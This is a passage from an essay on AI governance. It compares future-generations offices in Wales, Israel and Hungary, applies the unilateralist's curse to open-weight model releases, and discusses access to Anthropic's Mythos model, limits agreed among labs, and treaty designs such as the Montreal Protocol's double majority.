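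Reviews are expensive for such a small office. The Commissioner could once save for them from one year to the next, but Walker told the committee that new accounting rules had stopped him from holding reserves. The committee called this unacceptable. Walker still announced a third review in July 2026, on how ministers and public bodies plan for energy, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026).

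The Auditor General for Wales, who checks public bodies' spending, also examines whether they follow the Act's principles when they set their objectives. In his 2025 report, as quoted by the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee, he credited the Act with "changing conversations" and influencing daily decisions. But he found that some bodies had given the Act little or no explicit thought, and that it was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". He was better placed to judge the Act than the Commissioner, whose reputation depends partly on its success.

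Walker published his main report at about the same time, with 50 recommendations on subjects from preventive health spending to local food. According to the Commissioner's *Cymru Can* (2026), a briefing for the new Welsh Government, public bodies had adopted 22% of the recommendations and accepted another 30% by July 2026. Fifty bodies, 89% of those covered, had replied, although section 22 did not require them to. Twenty-seven supported a recommendation on paying the Real Living Wage, a voluntary rate above the legal minimum, and the number of accredited bodies had risen by 38%.

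That is a respectable response to a report without legal force. But some bodies would probably have raised wages anyway, and accepting a recommendation may require little of them. When Walker asked for something expensive, ring-fenced spending on prevention that nobody could divert in a bad year, the previous Welsh Government refused. Ministers replied that ring-fencing would restrict how institutions managed their own budgets, and that prevention should influence every decision.

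The Senedd committee heard from nearly 350 members of the public, most of whom knew little about the Act. They liked its aims once someone had explained them, but often thought that consultations were for show. One person said the council listened to residents about which benches to put in a park but ignored them on anything contentious. The Institute of Welsh Affairs warned of "future-generations washing", in which a body adopts the Act's vocabulary without changing what it does. An AI firm could do the same by appointing an adviser for future generations and quoting them in its launch announcements.

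In its March 2026 report, the committee described progress as mixed and implementation as too slow. It recommended considering a power for the Commissioner to start legal challenges against decisions that conflict with the Act. Howe proposed a narrower power to ask a court to act when a body fails to comply with a review. Under either proposal, a judge rather than the Commissioner would decide the case. Plaid Cymru promised before the May 2026 election to review the Act, and Walker has offered to work on the review with the new government.

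### Two stronger offices that did not last

Israel and Hungary both gave their offices more power than Wales gave its commissioner. In 2001 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, set up an internal Commission for Future Generations, led by a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could examine bills in a dozen policy areas, including health, education and technology but not defence, and demand information from ministries. The Knesset had to give him reasonable time to prepare an opinion. This let him delay bills, which could be almost as effective as a veto when a bill had a deadline.

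The Knesset did not replace Shoham when his term ended in 2006, and later repealed the law. Members complained about the cost and about an unelected official interfering in their work. Two researchers, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, cited the case to the Senedd committee as a warning against making a commissioner too powerful.

Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as ombudsman for future generations in 2008. Fülöp investigated complaints from the public, mostly about the environment. He could obtain documents, ask for the suspension of official decisions that threatened serious harm, and join court cases. Unlike the Welsh Commissioner, he could also call on a private company to stop damaging the environment illegally and take it to court if it refused. Of all these offices' powers, his were the most relevant to an AI release.

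Hungary's ombudsman for future generations lost most of his powers in January 2012, when a new constitution merged the country's separate ombudsmen into one office. The deputy responsible for future generations can investigate and advise but depends on the chief ombudsman for the most important formal steps.

The evidence that only weak offices survive is mixed. Israel's experience supports the idea fairly well, because legislators resented the power that made the commission effective. Hungary's supports it much less. The governing party was rewriting the whole constitution and merged the other ombudsmen too, so it would probably have merged a weaker office for future generations as well. The Welsh office may have survived partly because it seldom forces anyone to do anything they strongly oppose.

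An office's survival may depend as much on whom it obstructs as on how strong it is. Shoham could hold up the legislators who had the power to abolish his post. An office that could delay an AI company would instead annoy the company, which would have to persuade legislators to abolish the office. A company with enough money for lobbying might succeed, but it would have to make its case in public at some point, and the office could reply.

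### Brussels and New York

The Welsh Commissioner has contributed to discussions at the United Nations and worked with Glenn Micallef, who became the European Union's commissioner for intergenerational fairness, youth, culture and sport in December 2024. In 2025 the European Commission asked a panel of about 150 randomly chosen citizens what fairness between generations should mean, and it planned a strategy on the subject for 2026.

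Micallef's post gives him no power over AI models, which are a colleague's responsibility. But he belongs to the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act, and an advocate for future people who works alongside the responsible officials may achieve more than an outsider who writes to them. He would still have to persuade those officials before a developer published the weights.

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. Governments promised to consider later generations in their decisions and to manage the risks of new technologies as well as share their benefits. They also took note of a plan for a special envoy for future generations, and agreed to review progress at a high-level meeting during the session that opens in September 2028.

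The declaration is not legally binding and imposes no duty on companies. Its main value is that nearly every government has now accepted in principle that it owes something to people not yet born. Campaigners can quote that promise to a government that does nothing about irreversible releases.

### What the Commissioner has said about AI

Walker made AI a focus area of his strategy for 2023 to 2030. According to Khub's *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2024), he sees possible benefits for health care, transport and education, and wants Wales to adopt AI in a way that supports human rights, social well-being and fairness. He has pointed out that almost one in five people in Wales lack basic digital skills. These concerns cover how Welsh institutions use AI, but not whether a developer should have released the model.

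His most forceful intervention came in November 2026, when he asked the Welsh Government to stop approving new AI data centres until it had national guidance and safeguards (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). A charity that protects the Welsh countryside soon backed him, calling for a pause until someone had assessed the centres' combined effect on the environment (Shipton, 2026, *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales*).

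Earlier that month, ministers had taken over the decision on a huge data centre in Cardiff, less than 24 hours before the council's planning committee was due to consider it. Shipton (2026) reports in *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government* that opponents had feared councillors would approve the project. The Commissioner could not have taken over the decision himself. But a data centre needs planning permission before it is built, which gives him an authority to address and time to do so, whereas a developer needs no permission from Wales to publish model weights online.

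### A purchase in Wales and a release abroad

The Commissioner can much more easily influence the health board that wants a model to draft its letters. Suppose the board chooses a service that runs only on an American developer's servers. The Commissioner hears that changing supplier later would be very expensive under the contract, and opens a formal review. He can require the board to hand over its business case, risk assessment and record of consulting patients. The board might reply that the developer's commercial terms are confidential, and lawyers could then argue about whether the law forbids the board to share them.

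The Commissioner might recommend that the board test the model in Welsh every year, keep enough trained staff to write the letters without it, and insist on being able to take its data elsewhere. The board would have to take all reasonable steps to follow these recommendations, or publish its reason for refusing. He could not cancel the contract, and if the board had already signed it, his recommendations might mainly help the next health board.

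He might even recommend a model with open weights, because the health board could keep running it if the developer raised its prices or went out of business. That would be sensible advice for the long-term interests of Welsh patients, but a proxy who considered the model's effects on the whole world might have opposed publishing the weights. Although the Act tells public bodies to consider whether they can contribute to global well-being, a health board chooses among models that developers have already released, and refusing to use one would not withdraw it.

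Suppose the developer is about to publish the weights of a more dangerous model from its office in California. The developer is not on the Act's list of public bodies, so it has no duty to set well-being objectives or consider future generations in Wales. The Commissioner cannot open a review, demand the test results or make a recommendation that the developer must answer. The Act does let him advise anyone he thinks is taking steps that may contribute to the well-being goals, so he could write to the chief executive, who could ignore his advice.

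Welsh public bodies could exert some indirect influence by together refusing to buy from developers that publish dangerous models without outside testing, if procurement law allowed it. This might matter a little to a developer with large contracts in Wales, but not to one that gives its weights away and sells nothing to the Welsh public sector.

### What a similar office would need

An office for future generations would have to know about a planned release to affect it. Howe had years to prepare her case against the motorway because the government had to publish its plans and hold an inquiry. For open weights, the office would need compulsory notice, which a public right to object also depends on.

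The Welsh Act requires public bodies to give the Commissioner information relevant to a review. An AI office would also need this power, extended to private firms. It would need evaluators' full reports, including passages that firms had redacted from the public versions, and people who could understand them. The Commissioner's entire budget of £1.6 million would pay for only a few researchers at the salaries frontier laboratories offer, so the office would do better to commission existing evaluators to answer its questions than to run its own tests.

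Next, the office would need a way to bring its objection to someone who could stop the release. Giving it a veto would be as hard to justify as giving a proxy the deciding vote. Howe's idea of applying to a court would suit a release better, if the developer had to wait for the answer. For instance, a firm might give 60 days' notice that it plans to publish a biology model. By day 20, the office asks why the firm couldn't do almost as much good by giving hospitals secured copies instead, and by day 40 the firm has to reply in public. If the reply is poor, the office asks a judge or regulator to extend the wait by 30 days while evaluators study that alternative. The judge or regulator hears from both patients and the office before deciding.

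The head of the office should not depend on the officials and firms that want the release. It would help if parliament funded the office for several years at a time, and if the head served a single fixed term and ministers could not dismiss them over an unwelcome objection. The office should cover only releases whose effects nobody can undo, because if it objected to every chatbot, people would soon stop listening and it would lose its funding.

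The Senedd could not create such an office by itself, because national security, product safety and internet services are mostly matters for the UK Parliament. Parliament could pass a law for British developers, but the firms that build the most capable models are mainly American and Chinese. Even with all these powers, a British office would have no direct way to delay a release by a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou that had no staff, servers or customers in Britain.

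## Can one country's procedure answer for everyone affected?

Every national procedure has the same weakness as that British office. Congress could pass the strictest AI bill before it, and a developer in Beijing could still publish its model's weights. The bank customer in Nairobi would be affected by the release but couldn't vote in either country.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

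In 1859 an Australian grazier, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two rabbits to hunt, which many other people could have done but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this case in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate a general problem. When any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, it happens as soon as the most optimistic of them favours it. The more people can act, the more likely it is that one of them has badly misjudged the step.

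This can happen even when everyone wants what is best for all and people's estimates are right on average, as the paper's model assumes. Auctions have a similar problem, because the bidder with the highest estimate wins and often pays too much.

Suppose five developers could each release a harmful model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases a harmful model is 41%. If they face three such models in turn, that chance rises to 79%.

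Suppose the five vote and follow the majority. A harmful model is then released only if at least three make the same mistake, which has about a 0.9% chance of happening. Requiring unanimity would make a harmful release almost impossible, but developers can also wrongly object to a good model. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful model comes out | Chance that a good model stays in |
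|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving everyone a veto thus blocks good releases as often as letting everyone act alone permits bad ones. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two as the same problem in reverse, citing the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A veto might still be the better choice for a model that could cause a pandemic, because wrongly releasing it would be worse than wrongly blocking it. It would be a poor choice for a model that mainly sped up medical research.

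These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent, and real developers' errors are not. Developers use similar tests, read the same papers and sometimes invite the same evaluators. If all five relied on one test that was wrong 10% of the time, the chance of a harmful release would be 10% under every rule, so voting would not help. If instead there were a 5% chance that a flaw in a common test misled everyone, and separate errors brought each developer's total error rate to 10%, the chance that at least one releases would fall to about 28%, but the chance that a majority approves would rise from 0.9% to about 5%. Shared errors therefore make a vote much less reassuring, though they also make acting alone somewhat less dangerous. Developers that want a useful second opinion from one another should probably test the model in different ways.

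A developer can also correct for the curse on its own, by considering why its rivals have held back. In one version of the model, where good and bad initiatives are equally common, the only person able to act should go ahead whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people can act, each should wait until the estimated benefit is as large as a typical error in the estimate. A developer about to publish weights that four rivals have kept private should therefore ask whether they noticed a risk it missed. But their restraint may be weak evidence of danger, because firms also keep weights private to sell access.

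One objection is that people who defied their peers have done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with his security clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour their advice, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them. The objection has some force for open weights, because a rule that required rivals' consent would let established firms suppress a competitor. But the case for tolerating mavericks is much weaker where one mistake could kill millions of people, for example by helping someone start an epidemic, which Ellsberg's leak could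 not have done.

### Weights from Beijing, Paris and Seattle

Developers in several countries published powerful models in the autumn of 2026. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 in late October. The Chinese firm Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from its model's training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%.

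There is no evidence that any of these releases did serious harm, and Moonshot gave up some performance to reduce the risk. But Moonshot decided for itself how much hacking ability was acceptable in a model that nobody can recall. An American regulator could have forbidden every American firm to publish such a model without affecting that decision. Bostrom and colleagues generally favour deferring to existing laws, but warn that where no international law applies, deferring to national laws moves the unilateralist's curse to the level of countries, so the most optimistic country decides.

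A refusal in one country can still give software makers time to prepare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models comparable to its Mythos within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI likewise expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. If the leading developer waits six months and software makers use that time to fix the worst flaws in their products, the eventual release of a comparable model elsewhere will do less damage.

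American restraint may also slow developers abroad. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that if American firms built less capable models, Chinese firms would have less to imitate or steal. This is plausible for a company that mostly copies, but American restraint would do little to slow one with good methods of its own. The United States can therefore have some influence over when dangerous abilities spread, but it can't decide for the whole world that they won't be developed.

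Developers often conclude that they may as well release a model because somebody else will. That is reasonable if a rival really is about to publish something equally dangerous, but if all five developers reason this way, they could all release a model that each thought should stay private.

### Which foreigners got Mythos?

Keeping the weights private avoids an irreversible release, but someone must then choose who may use the model. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), it let eleven American companies and organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain such software also got access.

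Much of this work protected foreigners too. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls, and several in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. The maintainers fixed them, and a bank in Nairobi benefits as soon as it installs the update. But the bank also has its own software, which nobody at Apple or Microsoft will examine.

Germany's central bank urged the EU to demand access to Anthropic's Mythos model, because banks could not otherwise test their defences against an attacker who had it. The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reported in May that the White House had spent weeks blocking Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more organisations. American officials worried about misuse and thought the necessary security was not yet in place. The NSA was already using the model. Britain's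 AI Security Institute had also been able to test it, according to CSO Online (2026), while EU regulators were largely left out.

Foreigners did not all want the same access to Mythos. Switzerland's financial regulator warned that giving banks immediate, broad access could endanger them, because they might find more flaws than their staff could handle. Secrecy did not provide complete protection either, since The Next Web reports that unauthorised users got into Mythos soon after its launch.

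The European Commission had to lobby Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. It sent officials to San Francisco, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to its own model for finding software flaws. Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament the week before, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Whether European officials could examine a new threat therefore depended on which American company had built the model.

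In June, after weeks of work with the US government and others, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It said that, for most of them, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion is sensible but favours large countries and suppliers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not name the new members. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, all friendly to the United States and none in Africa or Latin America.

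Ten days later, the export order cut off foreigners' access to the newer Mythos 5 and, in practice, everyone else's. When the government relented, "a set of US organizations" regained access first. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality. That could make the next order less disruptive for Americans and worse for everyone else. If a future order affected only foreigners, few of the people who lost access could vote against the officials responsible.

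Under the June executive order on testing, the developer and the US government choose the trusted partners together. This is better than a firm choosing alone, but only for Americans. The staff of a hospital in Jakarta can't vote for those officials, and the hospital doesn't buy enough from the firm to influence it. Since October, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access, so outsiders can at least request it. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work, but has not said who would appoint it.

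A government could consult foreigners before it decides, without giving them a vote. The Espoo Convention, an environmental treaty that mainly covers Europe, already works in a similar way. A country planning a nuclear power station that might seriously harm its neighbours must notify them, give their residents the same chance to comment as its own, and take the comments into account, but it still makes the decision. A regulator that required 60 days' notice of an open-weight release could accept objections from abroad and answer the serious ones. This would take little effort, and it could reveal dangers that Americans had overlooked, such as vulnerabilities in old banking software still common in East Africa. But people in Nairobi would have no way to punish a regulator that ignored them.

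### Limits agreed among firms

Firms could deal with the curse by agreeing to hold back together. Scientists did this in 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in California drew up safety guidelines the next year. AI developers have far more money at stake than those microbiologists did, and some of them are in countries that regard each other as rivals.

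On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present these limits as a way to keep people in charge. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a firm that cheated.

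They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

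Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own losses, but finds loss inadequate as a limit. Each company tests its models on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at one may not mean the same at another. Loss also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone would encourage firms to do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

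Better measurement may be possible. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record all its computing work and disclose what share goes into making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown reduces that share from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. They accept that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. Auditors would need to see much of what firms now keep secret.

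Even a perfect measure would not give the firms a mandate. Altman and Brockman accept that society must decide how far AI should surpass people, but their proposal leaves the agreement to the laboratories. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that if only those able to act can vote, the vote may exclude people who lack the ability because they thought the project unwise and never pursued it. A vote among frontier developers leaves out every scientist who refused to join one, so it probably favours going ahead. It also leaves out the millions of people the decision affects.

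Competing firms that agree to restrict their products may also break competition law, so they would probably need a government's permission. Lifland and colleagues report that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July to support an international effort to control the pace of development. Government backing would give an agreement among American firms a better mandate and a way to punish cheating, but Moonshot, a Chinese firm, could still publish a model that the members had agreed to withhold.

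### An agreement between Washington and Beijing

Together, the United States and China could bind most of the developers that matter. In September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reports that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account said AI should always remain under human control.

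Neither government has promised to stop or delay any release. They could start with a modest duty, such as warning each other 30 days before a developer in either country publishes the weights of a model above an agreed level of hacking or biological ability. Each could then share its testers' findings with the other. The two countries' testers use different methods and have little reason to flatter each other, so their errors might be more independent than those of five companies in California.

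Such an agreement would have a mandate from American voters, at least if Congress approved it. Chinese citizens cannot remove their leaders in a competitive election, and Kenyans and Indonesians would have no say in it. They might still be better off, because an agreement that prevented a pandemic would protect them too. But the two governments could also agree to ban open weights mainly to keep powerful models for themselves. A Kenyan hospital that relied on a Chinese open model could then not get that model's successor, and neither government would have an interest in objecting. Publishing the agreement's terms and letting other governments comment would make that motive harder to hide.

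### A body that includes everyone else

An international body could give those other countries a vote. In June, Altman and Pachocki called for one that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. In September, Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. A company can't authorise such a body, so national governments would have to create it by treaty and give it powers over firms on their territory. Its mandate would therefore be only as good as theirs. Kenya's government could represent the bank customer in Nairobi, but people under a dictatorship would be represented by a government they didn't choose.

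The voting rule would matter as much as the membership. If the Security Council had to approve each release, and each of its five permanent members had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, it would block 41% of good releases, even if no member used its veto to hurt a rival's industry. Requiring unanimity can also keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never come into force because several of the 44 named countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

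The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, has a better rule. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote, if that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds even members that voted against it. In practice, members have usually reached consensus, perhaps partly because no single country could block a decision indefinitely. A treaty on AI could use the same double majority to set the level of danger above which nobody may publish a model's weights. Countries without frontier laboratories, such as Kenya and Indonesia, would then help to set the limit.

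The comparison has limits. Governments had good evidence that the chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and industry developed substitutes. Evidence about what a new model can do is much less certain, and a country that thinks it is ahead may refuse to let others vote on its releases. The Protocol also restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, but a developer that gives its weights away has no exports to lose. Members could instead refuse to sell advanced chips or rent computing power to developers in countries that did not join. That would work only if the main suppliers of chips joined, and it would do nothing about a model whose weights were already public.
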